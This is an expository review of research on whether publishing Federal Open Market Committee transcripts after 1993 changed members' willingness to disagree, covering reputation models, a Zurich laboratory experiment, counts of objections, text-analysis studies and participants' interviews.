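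In the two-member example, outsiders never learned which recommendation was right. If they do learn, the second member no longer gains by agreeing. When the two members' opinions conflict, the two possible recommendations are equally likely to be correct. A correct recommendation raises the second member's reputation to 2/3 and a wrong one lowers it to zero, so the expected reputation is 1/3 whether the member agrees or disagrees.

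Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, built a theory on the difference between showing outsiders what someone did and showing them the consequences. In his theory, showing the consequences helps because people then want to be right, but showing the action can do harm, even when outsiders also see the consequences.

His numerical example can be restated with a forecaster who must say whether a recession is coming. Recessions come half the time, and half of all forecasters are good. A good forecaster always recognises a coming recession but can only guess when none is coming, while a bad forecaster guesses in both cases.

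If outsiders learn only whether the forecast was right, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Honest forecasts are right 5/8 of the time. A correct forecast raises the forecaster's chance of being good to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's manuscript prints 2/5 for the wrong forecast, but his assumptions give 1/3, and the argument works with either number.)

If outsiders also see the forecast, they can tell the two kinds of mistake apart. A forecaster who missed a recession must be bad, because good forecasters never miss one, but a forecaster who wrongly predicted a recession may still be good. When a recession comes, predicting it raises the forecaster's reputation to 2/3, while missing it lowers it to zero. When none comes, the reputation stays at 1/2 whatever the forecast was. Predicting a recession every time can therefore only help the forecaster's reputation.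 These forecasts are right just half the time, and outsiders learn nothing from them about who is good.

This happens only when one answer reflects much better on the forecaster than the other. In Prat's example, good forecasters predict a recession half the time when none is coming. If that rate were a quarter or less, forecasters could be honest even in public. Publishing the forecasts would then be an improvement, since outsiders would learn more about the forecasters, who would behave as before.

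Prat's real-world evidence is thin. He cites 1992 research showing that American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored them more closely. Pension fund managers explained their strategies to clients, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

He also showed that acting openly does less harm when outsiders are more likely to see the consequences. He concluded that an organisation should not reveal a decision before its consequences are visible. This argument for a release lag does not depend on financial markets. After five years, readers of an FOMC transcript know what happened to inflation and unemployment, but not what would have happened at a different interest rate, so they can judge the members' advice only roughly.

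### Why members might exaggerate their differences

People who know how good they are may have the opposite incentive. Hansen and colleagues cite a 1996 article by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole and work by Gilat Levy, in which people who know their information is poor act unexpectedly to look clever. In Levy's 2007 article on committees, transparency makes members who know their own ability take contrary positions more often.

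Suppose that holding rates is the right decision 80 percent of the time, and everyone knows this. Half of the members are able and see the right answer. The other half know that they are guessing, so they are most useful if they always recommend holding. But then only able members would recommend a change, so observers would be certain that anyone who did was able. A member who recommended holding would have only a 44 percent chance of being able.

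Less able members would therefore start recommending changes to look able. They would do so in 20 percent of meetings, as often as able members, and four out of five of their recommendations for change would be wrong. Here too, if readers later learned the right answer, less able members would do better by recommending a hold, because recommending a change would usually expose them.

So whether transparency produces conformity or exaggeration depends partly on whether members know their own ability. Hansen and colleagues cite a theoretical result to this effect by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen. They also cite a study in which stock analysts with less than three years' experience stayed closer to the consensus forecast, which is consistent with people conforming while they are still establishing themselves. Either case could describe the FOMC. Its members have spent years learning how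 good their forecasts are, but economic forecasting gives even experts many reasons to doubt themselves.

### The Zurich experiment

No one can measure the ability or private information of real committee members, so Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, set up laboratory committees in which they controlled both. In May 2013, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in changing groups of three, with two voters and one observer in each group.

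In each round, the computer picked a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held 11 red and 9 blue. Each voter had a 25 percent chance of being well informed, which meant the ball they received always matched the jar's colour. The other voters got a ball drawn at random from the jar, which matched its colour 55 percent of the time. Voters knew whether they were well informed.

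The two voters first sent each other a message, red or blue, or declined to give a colour. They then chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the status quo. Afterwards the observer learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely each voter was to have been well informed. The voters' pay depended only on these estimates, not on whether the group had been right. The observer earned money mainly for accurate estimates.

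Fehrler and Hughes compared three levels of openness. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. With public votes, the observer also saw how each person had voted. With public discussion, the observer saw the votes and messages and followed the chat live. The groups chose the wrong colour at these rates:

| What the observer saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
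| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Public discussion made groups much worse than secrecy did at switching to red when they should have, but better at staying with blue when that was right. Both differences were statistically significant. The overall error rate rose from 27.0 to 33.3 percent, but chance could explain this increase, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error, judging by the figures Fehrler and Hughes give. An organisation that mostly fears making a wrong change might prefer public discussion.

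The students' conversations changed more clearly. Under secrecy, 91.5 percent of voters told their partner whether they were well informed, and almost none of them lied. When discussion was public, only 49.5 percent said whether they were well informed. Four-fifths of those voters claimed that they were, and about half of these claims were false.

Public discussion also made poorly informed voters less willing to change their minds. Under secrecy, they always switched when a partner who claimed to be well informed reported the other colour. With public discussion, they switched about 47 percent of the time. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that these voters would never switch in public, because a change of mind shows the observer that a voter was unsure. The observers tended to rate switchers only slightly lower. The students were also more honest than the theory predicted, perhaps because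 some disliked lying.

When votes were public but discussion was private, the theory predicted the same results as under secrecy, but the actual error rates were much closer to those with public discussion. This was probably because 19 percent of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour of their ball. The observer judged each voter separately, so a voter lost nothing when a misled partner voted wrongly, and could look better by comparison.

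Fehrler and Hughes point out that this middle arrangement resembles the FOMC before 1993, when the public could see members' votes but not their discussions. The closest match to the 1993 disclosure is therefore the step from public votes to public discussion. Overall, the error rate rose only from 30.8 to 33.3 percent in that step, which was not a statistically significant difference. Errors rose more, from 22.6 to 44.8 percent, in groups where the jar was red, only one voter was well informed, and the two voters had received different colours. In these groups, the well-informed voter knew the right answer and needed to convince the other.

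### How far students resemble central bankers

The students had an unusually strong reason to protect their reputations, because nothing else affected their pay. FOMC members also care about the economy, and they work with the same colleagues for years, which discourages them from misleading each other. Both differences suggest the experiment exaggerates the harm from openness. But an FOMC member has far more at stake than a student who lost an average of about 0.65 Swiss francs by switching votes.

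The Zurich groups also worked differently from the FOMC. The FOMC has up to twelve voters and a powerful chair, so its members may conform to the chair rather than to each other. The Zurich groups had two equal voters, and one of them could block a change. Their observer read the conversation immediately, while FOMC transcripts are released after five years. The observer also learned for certain which answer was right, which readers of FOMC transcripts never do.

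The experiment also left out preparation. Students received their information from a jar and could not get more by working harder, so openness could not have produced the discipline effect. The experiment therefore measures a possible harm of transparency but not its main possible benefit.

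## The first studies, 2005–2008: fewer spoken objections and possible private pre-meetings

To look for conformity in the real committee, researchers had to count disagreements. Ellen Meade, an economist who spent 25 years at the Federal Reserve Board, built the data set that the early studies share.

### Counting objections

Meade read the policy round of all 72 regular meetings from 1989 to 1997. For each speaker, she recorded whether they wanted a lower interest rate than Greenspan had just proposed, the same rate, or a higher one. This gave her 1,205 positions, 728 from voters and 477 from non-voters. She coded views on the bias in the same way.

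Meade had first tried the method in *Central Bank Decisions* (2002), on 40 meetings between 1992 and 1996. She counted the very few people who expressed no view on the rate as agreeing with Greenspan. Only 70 percent of voters' statements supported both his proposed rate and his proposed bias, but the committee adopted his rate at all 40 meetings. Meade pointed out that his proposals were not independent of his colleagues' views, since he no doubt had some idea of the likely consensus when he made them.

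In the full data, non-voters objected to the proposed rate more often than voters did (19.3 against 11.8 percent), a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap seems to arise mostly because all the non-voters were Reserve Bank presidents, while about half of the voters were governors, who objected less. The five presidents with a vote objected about 17 percent of the time, judging by counts for eight of the nine years, so having a vote seems to have made little difference.

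The early transcripts are harder to code. Meade warned in 2002 that in Greenspan's first years as chairman, members often discussed a target for borrowed reserves, the amount that banks borrow from the Fed, instead of the interest rate. The 2005 data include three of those years, 1989 to 1991. All three came before the disclosure, so coding mistakes may be more common in the pre-disclosure data.

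### Fewer objections after 1993

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the 1993 disclosure as a natural experiment. In its model, members speak one after another, and they want both to reach the right decision and to seem competent to outsiders. If outsiders can read the discussion, a member who mistakenly objects to the chairman's proposal will look uninformed. A member may therefore, but need not, keep quiet in public about a doubt that he or she would have raised in private.

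Meade and Stasavage then compared what members said before and after learning that the public would read it. Members were less likely to object to Greenspan's proposed rate after 1993, even after accounting for several measures of economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), found the same for the bias.

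Swank and colleagues' counts from Meade's data show the size of the fall most clearly. They left out 1993, because it is unclear at which meeting members began to expect publication, and compared the four years before it with the four years after. The counts cover only voting members. The figures for presidents are the totals minus the figures for governors.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
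| Meetings | 32 | 32 | |
| Positions stated by voters | 325 | 320 | |
| Spoken objections to the proposed rate | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| – by presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Votes against the decision | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| – by presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Members who objected but then voted in favour | 27 | 16 | −41% |
| Meetings with three or more spoken objections | 9 | 4 | −56% |

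Voters objected to the rate 14.8 percent of the time in the earlier period and 8.4 percent in the later one. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error if each position is treated as independent, but that overstates the precision because the same few people spoke at meeting after meeting.

The mistake that Meade later corrected was probably in her article's table, not in the data that the later studies rely on. Swank and colleagues worked from her data file years before she corrected the article, and their counts give 11.6 percent for the eight years they cover, close to her corrected figure.

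Meade and Stasavage suggested that transparency may have let Greenspan's views dominate policy, and mentioned the complaint that interest rates had been too low for too long. Their evidence does not show that transparency had this effect, because Greenspan's proposed rate also won at every meeting Meade examined from 1992 and 1993, before most members knew about the transcripts.

### What else changed around 1993

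A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of disclosure from those of anything else that changed at about the same time. Hansen and colleagues criticised the early studies for this reason, and later reanalysed the natural experiment by comparing newer members with veterans.

A turn in the business cycle could have affected how often members objected, because presidents and governors tend to disagree with the chairman in opposite directions. The Fed was cutting rates for most of 1989 to 1992 and raised them seven times between 1994 and 1997. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) reports that 78 percent of presidents' formal dissents between 1957 and 2013 favoured tighter policy, compared with 28 percent of governors'. The switch from cutting to raising rates should therefore have given presidents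 less to object to and governors more. Presidents did object less, but governors' objections also fell, from 17 to 5, which the business cycle does not explain. The economic controls that Meade and Stasavage used also make the cycle an unlikely explanation for the whole fall.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, checked whether monetary policy decisions had simply become easier to make and found that they had not. The committee departed from the bias it had adopted at the previous meeting eight times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Interest rates also strayed more often from the range suggested by Taylor rules, formulas that set the rate from inflation and the amount of slack in the economy. They counted ten rate changes in the later period and five in the earlier one, but this comparison is misleading because the Fed cut its rate by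 more than six percentage points between 1989 and 1992, mostly between meetings, and the count of five appears to leave those cuts out. None of these measures shows how much room there was for reasonable people to disagree.

Greenspan's authority had grown. He had been chairman for about a year and a half when Meade's data begin and for more than ten years when they end. Meade noted in 2002 that George Krause had studied votes from 1967 to 1990 and found that formal dissent became less common the longer a chairman served. Krause attributed this to the growing number of officials appointed during the chairman's term.

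A gradual rise in authority should produce a gradual decline in objections. Subtracting Swank and colleagues' counts from Meade's corrected totals leaves about 11 objections in 83 positions for 1993, or 13 percent. That is close to the rate for the previous four years, and six of the eight meetings in 1993 took place before the October disclosure. This looks more like a drop after 1993 than a steady decline, although 11 objections are too few to be sure.

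The Board's membership also changed. Wayne Angell left in February 1994, Alan Blinder had arrived by the start of 1995 and Laurence Meyer joined in 1996. With only seven governors, losing two or three who often disagreed could explain most of the fall in governors' objections. Controlling for economic conditions cannot correct for this. A better test is to compare the same people before and after the change in disclosure, as Hansen and colleagues later did.

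In February 1994, the committee also began announcing rate changes immediately. Members may have cared more about appearing united once markets learned of decisions the same day. Only two regular meetings took place between the disclosure and the first such announcement, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the two reforms.

Finally, the light editing of transcripts from 1994 on could have removed short interjections and so distorted counts of interruptions. It is much less likely to have affected Meade's data, because an editor could have changed those only by deleting or reversing a member's stated position on the interest rate.

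### The test using votes

Meade and Stasavage also applied their statistical model to votes, which could, in principle, test several of these alternatives at once. The public could see members' votes both before and after 1993, so publishing transcripts should not have changed how members voted. But new members or a more powerful chairman should have reduced dissenting votes as well as spoken objections. They found no effect of the disclosure on votes.

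In the raw counts, dissenting votes fell by 63 percent, more than spoken objections did. In 2002, Meade had reported a similar fall, from 8.9 percent of votes between August 1987 and the end of 1993 to 3.6 percent between 1994 and August 2002. She suggested at the time that the disclosure might have caused it.

Both results can be right, because the model adjusts for economic conditions and the raw counts do not. But there were only about 55 dissenting votes in the nine years, so the model could easily have missed a real change. The test therefore does little to rule out the other explanations, since something seems to have reduced disagreement in votes, which had been public all along.

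Swank and colleagues' second check concerned members who objected aloud and then voted for the proposal. They expected fewer such reversals once readers could compare members' words with their votes, and the number did fall, from 27 to 16. However, the share of objectors who went on to vote in favour was 56 percent in the earlier period and 59 percent in the later one, so reversals became rarer because members objected less often.

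### How a pre-meeting protects reputations

Swank and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which predicts less dissent in both speech and votes. They thought members still disagreed but had moved part of the argument into untranscribed informal discussions before the meetings.

In their 2006 model, two governors and one president decide whether to change the interest rate. As in the earlier two-member example, able members are always right, the others can only guess, and no member knows which kind they are. All three want to make the right decision, but they also want to look able, and outsiders never learn whether the decision was correct. To put numbers on their formulas, suppose that half of all members are able.

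If the three simply hold an open meeting, transparency works as its supporters hope. Members say what they think, because each member's opinion is more likely than not to match the others', so honesty gives the best chance of agreeing. They also gain nothing by distorting the decision itself, because outsiders now judge them by their statements.

But outsiders also see any disagreement. If all three agree, outsiders put each one's chance of being able at 64 percent. If they split two to one, the estimate stays at 50 percent for each of the two in the majority and falls to 17 percent for the dissenter.

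The governors work in the same place, so they can easily talk before the open meeting. Suppose they find that they disagree. If they take that disagreement into the meeting, the president will side with one of them, so each governor has an even chance of being the odd one out, and their expected reputation is 33 percent. If they settle on a common position instead, neither will be alone, and the president will agree with them half the time. Their expected reputation then rises to 57 percent, as long as outsiders do not suspect that they have met.

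This can make the decision worse. Suppose that two favourable opinions out of three are enough to justify a rate change. When the governors disagree, which happens in three meetings out of eight, the president's opinion should decide, and following it would be right 75 percent of the time. But once the governors have agreed on a position, they can outvote the president, and their position is right only half the time. In the model, they choose to leave the rate alone because wrongly leaving it does less harm than wrongly changing it. They do this only if they care enough about their reputations to accept worse decisions.

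The result depends on who can attend the private meeting. If all three members can, they share all their information there, as they would in a secret meeting, and the public learns nothing from the official one. If only the governors can attend, the public sees where they disagree with the president, but the committee may not learn what the president knows.

Members are limited in what they can settle in private because they still have to carry it out in the official meeting. *Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007) showed that the member who cares least about reputation has the most reason to break a private agreement, and will do so only if it changes the decision. The worse the agreed decision, the more tempting it is to speak up. The paper also found that members still want to meet beforehand when outsiders will eventually learn what the right decision was, because hearing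 everyone's opinion helps each member say something that later proves correct. A long release lag would therefore not remove the motive for pre-meetings.

### Did the governors settle matters beforehand?

Swank and colleagues acknowledged that the FOMC differs from this model in important ways. Its chairman is far more powerful than the other members, and publishing transcripts after five years is only a small step toward open meetings. The model still predicts that governors should have changed more than presidents, and this can be checked.

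Governors' spoken objections fell by 71 percent and presidents' by 29 percent. The contrast is smaller in absolute numbers, with 12 fewer objections from governors and 9 fewer from presidents, and the two groups stated about the same number of positions. Four years of data are too few to show convincingly that the governors reacted more strongly.

Over a longer period, governors' share of dissenting votes fell from 55 percent in 1957–1993 to 5 percent in 1994–2013. Calomiris and Mamaysky report that governors cast 208 dissents and presidents cast 241 from 1957 to 2013. Governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissents after 1993, which leaves them with 204 of the 373 before then. Their share stayed low for years after Greenspan retired in January 2006, so his personal authority cannot fully explain the drop.

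Calomiris and Mamaysky conclude that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the recorded meeting. The votes alone do not establish this, because governors might also have stopped dissenting if U.S. presidents had appointed people who agreed more with the chairman. The transcript rule also does not determine how often governors dissent, since two voted against the decision in January 2026, when the rule was still in force. In a 2026 research note, *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected*, the bank MUFG forecast a lasting rise in dissent that would depend on the next chairman and on how political the Fed became.

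Meyer's 2004 memoir, which Swank and colleagues quote, is direct testimony that private discussions took place. Meyer wrote that Greenspan visited the governors to make sure he had the votes for his recommendation. Greenspan later gave up these visits and used the Board's own meeting, on the Monday before the FOMC met, to tell the governors which way he was leaning. The presidents did not take part in the Monday discussions. Meyer called them a real exchange of ideas, with governors questioning each other, unlike the prepared presentations of the following day.

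Meyer had described something similar in his 1998 lecture. He said governors sometimes discussed interest rates at their weekly meetings, particularly shortly before an FOMC meeting, and also talked informally with each other. The chairman was therefore likely to know how they were leaning.

This is good evidence that pre-meetings existed, but not that the disclosure caused them. Meyer joined the Board in 1996, so he could not have seen what Greenspan did before 1993. A chairman also has reason to count his votes in advance whether or not transcripts are published. Swank and colleagues quote Frederick Schultz, a former governor, who said in a 1988 book that governors should argue in Board meetings "but close ranks in public". So governors were already trying to keep their arguments private under the old rules, although they still dissented often.

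Swank and colleagues also argued that their explanation fits the style of the meetings better than Meade and Stasavage's does. They reasoned that members who were copying earlier speakers should have needed prepared statements less after 1993, yet Meade and Stasavage reported more of them. This objection is weaker than it looks, because members read prepared statements mostly in the economic round, while Meade's data come from the policy round. Members could easily have prepared their remarks on the economy more carefully and also become more reluctant to contradict the chairman, so both explanations may be partly right.

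### How much could move out of the room

The whole committee could not easily meet off the record. The presidents worked in twelve cities, and the staff transcribed the committee's conference calls as well as its meetings. Even in Washington, the open-meetings law can treat a policy discussion among a majority of the governors as an official meeting, which may be one reason Greenspan visited them individually. He could have telephoned the presidents one at a time, but that would have been slower and would not have let them debate each other.

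The presidents' objections also suggest that the official meeting still mattered. They made 22 of the 27 spoken objections between 1994 and 1997, and they cast nearly all the dissenting votes over the next two decades. If the committee had settled everything beforehand, these disagreements should have largely disappeared too. Pre-meetings therefore explain the governors' silence more plausibly than the smaller decline in the presidents' objections.

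Meade has become more cautious about what the committee lost. In a 2026 interview with the journalist Kathleen Hays, published as *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, she said that after the Fed began releasing transcripts, members spoke for longer, relied on prepared remarks and interrupted each other less. But she was not sure that they had stopped debating, since people can disagree in prepared statements. She recalled that when she left the Fed in 2021, members still brought different views to meetings and kept discussing them over coffee.

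## Later readings of the transcripts and participants' recollections, 2013–2017

Meade's data show whether a member objected to Greenspan's proposal, but not whether anyone gave reasons or responded to a colleague. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers used software to search the transcripts for these signs of a good discussion. They reached conflicting conclusions about the effect of disclosure, largely because they measured different things.

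### Words of argument

Gardner and Woolley tried to measure reasoning by compiling a long list of words and phrases that people use when they give reasons, then calculating the share of sentences in each meeting from 1978 to 2007 that contained at least one. If the list includes "because", this method counts the invented sentence "We should wait because orders are falling" as reasoning, but not "Orders are falling, let's wait", which makes the same argument.

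The share rose from 14.3 percent before the disclosure to 18.6 percent after. But the rise began almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before the disclosure. The two researchers therefore built a statistical model that also accounted for who was chairman, economic conditions, members' length of service, and whether the meeting produced a rate change or a formal dissent. In this model, the disclosure had no significant effect on reasoning.

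Leadership did have an effect, and the Volcker and Greenspan chairmanships both stood out. Members also used more reasoning words when they took part more equally and when they disagreed more often. These last two findings are only correlations, since a hard decision could make members both disagree more and explain themselves more.

Gardner and Woolley's model holds disagreement constant, so it would miss any loss of reasoning that occurred because the disclosure discouraged disagreement. They checked for this by leaving out disagreement and equality of participation, separately and together, and the main result did not change. They also found no significant effect of the disclosure on disagreement, which conflicts with Meade and Stasavage. One possible reason is that Gardner and Woolley measured disagreement across the whole meeting, while Meade recorded only objections to the chairman's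 proposals in the policy round.

They also looked for other signs of conversation. Members addressed each other by name as often as before, and the discussion passed between speakers just as often. Informal contractions such as "I'm" became less common immediately after the disclosure but largely recovered. Members may have watched their words at first and then relaxed, although the light editing that began with the 1994 transcripts could also have removed some contractions.

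The word list's main weakness is that it treats a speech and a reply alike. A member who reads out a page full of words like "therefore" scores well even if nothing on it responds to what others have just said. The model also depends heavily on comparing Greenspan's first six years as chairman with his later ones, since he was chairman for most of the period after 1993. Gardner and Woolley concluded that releasing transcripts after five years did not hurt the committee's deliberations. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that members did not noticeably reduce their use of reasoning words.

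### Similar language

*Hanging on every word* (Acosta and Meade, 2015) used a common measure of text similarity to study the statements that the committee issues after its meetings. The score runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. When neither of two sentences repeats a word, the score equals the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts.

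Two speakers who want opposite things can get an almost perfect score. For example, the invented sentences "We should raise rates today" and "We should not raise rates today" share five words and are five and six words long, so their score is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91.

Acosta (2015), in *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency*, applied a more advanced method, latent semantic analysis, to transcripts and minutes from 1976 to 2008. This method treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same texts, as "jobs" and "employment" do. He found that after a 1978 law required the Fed to report to Congress in more detail, the minutes conveyed more of what happened in meetings, and that transparency increased again after the decision to publish transcripts. But after 1993, members also varied less in how much their remarks differed in content, which Acosta interpreted as growing conformity.

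That is a plausible reading, but this variation can shrink for other reasons. If members who used to say only "I agree" began giving full statements on the same subjects as everyone else, the members' contributions would look more alike even if nobody had become more reluctant to disagree. Two former secretaries of the committee remember a change of this kind.

The same result has been described both as conformity and as a lack of deliberation. Acosta (2014), in *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency*, an undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, called it a "decreasing degree of deliberation". The two differ, since members who listen carefully to each other may well end up discussing the same subjects in the same terms.

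In *How Federal Reserve Discussions Respond to Increased Transparency*, Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg (2015) compared the transcripts with the summaries the committee had always published soon after its meetings. Staff write these summaries for the public, so a discussion that starts to resemble them has probably become more suited to outside readers. For example, a member who once said "I think the shops are in trouble" might now say "Growth in consumer spending is slowing".

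In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three researchers reported that the language of the meetings and the summaries became much more similar after the disclosure, mostly because the language of the meetings changed. A few words accounted for nearly all of the effect. Members used "growth", "market" and "inflation" more, and "think" much less. To check whether members had changed only their wording, the researchers used the definitions in a dictionary of economics to identify words with related meanings. They concluded that most of the change was in what members talked about.

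The decline of "think" fits Greenspan's 1993 warning to Congress that "the tentative posing of new ideas would likely disappear". People reading from a text have less need to say "I think" than people working out an idea aloud. But someone tidying a transcript can also easily cut "I think" from the start of a sentence. Egesdal and his co-authors considered whether the transcripts had become a different kind of record and rejected the idea based on historical evidence about how the staff produced them. They may have been too confident, since the Fed reports that its staff began preparing and editing the transcripts differently with the 1994 meetings.

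Changes in monetary policy could also have affected the members' vocabulary. As they turned from borrowed reserves to interest rates and the economic outlook, they would have had more reason to mention growth and inflation, regardless of who would read the transcripts.

### Why the results differ

The same remark can count as good deliberation on one measure and not on another. Suppose that Greenspan has just proposed a rate increase, and different members give these invented replies:

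| Reply | Contains a reasoning word? | Resembles the published summary? | Counts as an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, Alan. Give it another month." | No | No | Yes |
| "I support the increase because growth and inflation are strong." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Bob's story about the car dealers changed my mind. I'm with you." | No | No | No |

If disclosure led members to replace blunt refusals with prepared statements of support, reasoning words would become more common, members' language would grow more similar, and spoken objections would fall. All of these findings could therefore be correct even if members were responding to each other less. None of the measures would detect the member who changed his mind after listening to Bob, although changing people's minds is one of the main reasons to hold a meeting.

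More recent evidence on disagreement fits Meade and Stasavage's findings better than the claim that nothing changed. Ortiz and Rodrigo scored the committee's published records with software trained on the language of members who cast formal dissents. They report that the 1993 reform halved the disagreement in those records, which is similar to the 44 percent fall in voting members' spoken objections. But the committee also began publishing its minutes in their present form in 1993, so some of the fall in the published records may reflect how the staff wrote the minutes.

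### Asking the participants

In 2013, the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey published a book on deliberation in American monetary policy. She used software that sorts passages into themes by which words occur together to analyze congressional hearings and FOMC transcripts from the chairmanships of G. William Miller, Volcker and Greenspan. The software would put "Inflation expectations are rising" and "Inflation expectations are falling" under the same theme. It would have trouble classifying "You've convinced me" because it contains no economic vocabulary.

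This method shows what a committee talks about and who raises which subjects. Schonhardt-Bailey found that members of Congress rarely discussed the details of monetary policy at hearings on it. She and Andrew Bailey, a Bank of England official who later became its governor, also studied the meetings of 1979 and 1980 and concluded that Volcker's arguments had helped persuade his colleagues to adopt a much tougher policy on inflation. But the method cannot isolate the effect of the disclosure. *In Their Own Words* (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey, 2011), a draft chapter of the book, acknowledges that text analysis captures what people say but not why they say it or how the discussion affects their decisions.

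Schonhardt-Bailey interviewed 22 people from the Fed and Congress, most of them between September 2010 and February 2011. Of the eleven former FOMC members and officials who gave a view on the transcripts, seven said publication had not harmed deliberation and four said it had.

The count is less lopsided than it seems, because two of the seven never attended a meeting after the disclosure. Stephen Axilrod left the Fed in 1986, and Lee Hoskins had left the Cleveland bank before October 1993, when his successor, Jerry Jordan, took part in Greenspan's conference calls. Four of the others clearly held positions both before and after the change, and they were evenly divided. Jordan and Alfred Broaddus of the Richmond bank saw no harm in publication. Lawrence Lindsey and Donald Kohn thought it had made the meetings worse, though Kohn was much milder about it.

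Jordan said that he spoke without any notes so that he could look his colleagues in the eye, and that having a transcript never inhibited him. Broaddus recalled that most members had always brought some kind of statement, even if only bullet points. He thought they might have been copying the staff, who read their presentations word for word.

Lindsey said keeping the tapes had "ruined the deliberative process" and that members now gave only "set-piece speeches". He was still angry that nobody had told him about the recordings when he joined the Board, and thought the people responsible should have been fired. His later judgment is consistent with his position in 1993, when he wanted the transcripts never to be released.

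Alan Blinder, who joined after the disclosure, was equally critical. In 1995 he had presented the proposal to keep taping, but he told Schonhardt-Bailey that he would have liked to turn the recorder off because people read scripts into the microphone. He also blamed the format, in which members spoke in turn, and if the twelfth speaker contradicted the second, Greenspan almost never asked the second to reply. The problem with the format predated the disclosure. Hoskins, who knew only the earlier meetings, remembered having to raise his hand and wait on a list kept by the secretary instead of answering a colleague directly.

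### How the scripts spread

Vincent Reinhart, the committee's secretary from 2001 to 2007, offered an explanation for the shift to prepared texts in a 2012 client note that the research firm Wrightson reproduces. From 1994, members received a rough draft of their remarks a few weeks after each meeting, and most discovered they were much less articulate than they had imagined. Some began to bring prepared texts, others followed, and this "readiness race" ended with virtually everyone reading aloud.

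In his interview, Reinhart called the result a worse way of sharing information. Three people might announce the same "little-noted fact" within half an hour, because none of them had changed their text after hearing the others. Members who wanted to influence a decision started giving speeches before the meeting, while their colleagues were still writing.

On this account, the change came partly from members seeing their own words within weeks, which would help explain why the five-year publication lag did not prevent it. Alice Rivlin, the Fed's vice chair from 1996 to 1999, said of the lag, "Five years, I mean, who cares about that?" She may not have worried about readers five years away, and her colleagues may still have prepared more carefully because they disliked their draft transcripts.

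Kohn also remembered prepared statements becoming more common and longer. Members no longer felt they could just say they agreed with the previous speaker, because people would see it in five years. He recalled that at the first meeting after the decision to publish, Thomas Melzer of the St. Louis bank shocked his colleagues by reading a statement in a monotone "to make a point", so at least one of the early scripts was apparently a protest. But Kohn thought the change mainly affected the economic round. In the policy round, he sometimes brought a handwritten list of points but always responded to what he had heard, and he believed others did much the same.

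Gardner and Woolley quote a harsher description from Ernest Patrikis, a New York Fed official who left in 1998. In his view, a vigorous and unscripted debate had turned into a "choreographed performance".

Reserve Bank presidents were generally less troubled by publication. All five whom Schonhardt-Bailey interviewed said it had done no harm, and all four critics had worked at the Board in Washington. The presidents had always brought reports from their districts, so prepared statements may have seemed normal to them.

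Another participant expressed a similar view in Forbes when the 2008 transcripts came out. The writer attended meetings from 1991 to 2004, which fits Robert McTeer, president of the Dallas bank in those years. He had assumed that the microphones in the table were there to amplify voices. He asked himself how much publication had affected the discussions and answered "not at all, or, at least, not much". He had reread many transcripts from his time on the committee and found they sounded much as the meetings had felt. That suggests the transcripts are accurate, but it does not show that the meetings stayed the same after publication began.

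### Did scripted meetings still change minds?

A prepared statement may still be useful. Most of those interviewed said members had usually made up their minds before a meeting, and that persuasion took place over several meetings. Hoskins, who left before the disclosure, said his position was fixed before the meeting about 70 percent of the time. Blinder thought the vote was almost entirely predictable at any one meeting but not at later ones. He would make a point in the hope that it would sink in by the next meeting or the one after, which Kohn called planting seeds.

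If members mostly persuade each other in this way, a text written before the meeting can still respond to what colleagues said six weeks earlier. Studies that look for exchange within a single meeting would miss that response. Unlike the others, William Poole of the St. Louis bank, who took office in 1998, brought no text and said that he sometimes changed his view during the discussion.

The interviews give mixed evidence on whether disclosure drove the real debate into private pre-meetings. Lindsey said "all the fun stuff" now happened outside the room, but added "I assume", since he had left in 1997. Blinder and Reinhart described much the same private contacts between Greenspan and the governors as Meyer had. But Jordan thought Burns and Volcker had been more likely to know the governors' positions in advance, long before anyone expected transcripts to be published. Cathy Minehan, president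 of the Boston bank from 1994 to 2007, said the presidents made a point of never telling each other how they would vote.

### How far to trust these memories

Most of these people were recalling events from more than 15 years earlier, and they had heard others argue about the transcripts ever since. Their memories are most reliable on what anyone in the room could see. Blinder, Lindsey, Reinhart, Kohn and Patrikis all describe members reading from scripts, and the declining use of "think" in the transcripts is consistent with their accounts. Broaddus's memory of earlier bullet points suggests that the habit began before 1993 and spread afterward.

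Statements about motives deserve less weight. Minehan and Rivlin said that they never thought about publication while speaking, and they may well be right about themselves. But few people would admit that they had kept quiet to protect their reputation, and those who adjusted gradually might not have noticed. Members would also often not know what their colleagues had decided not to say.

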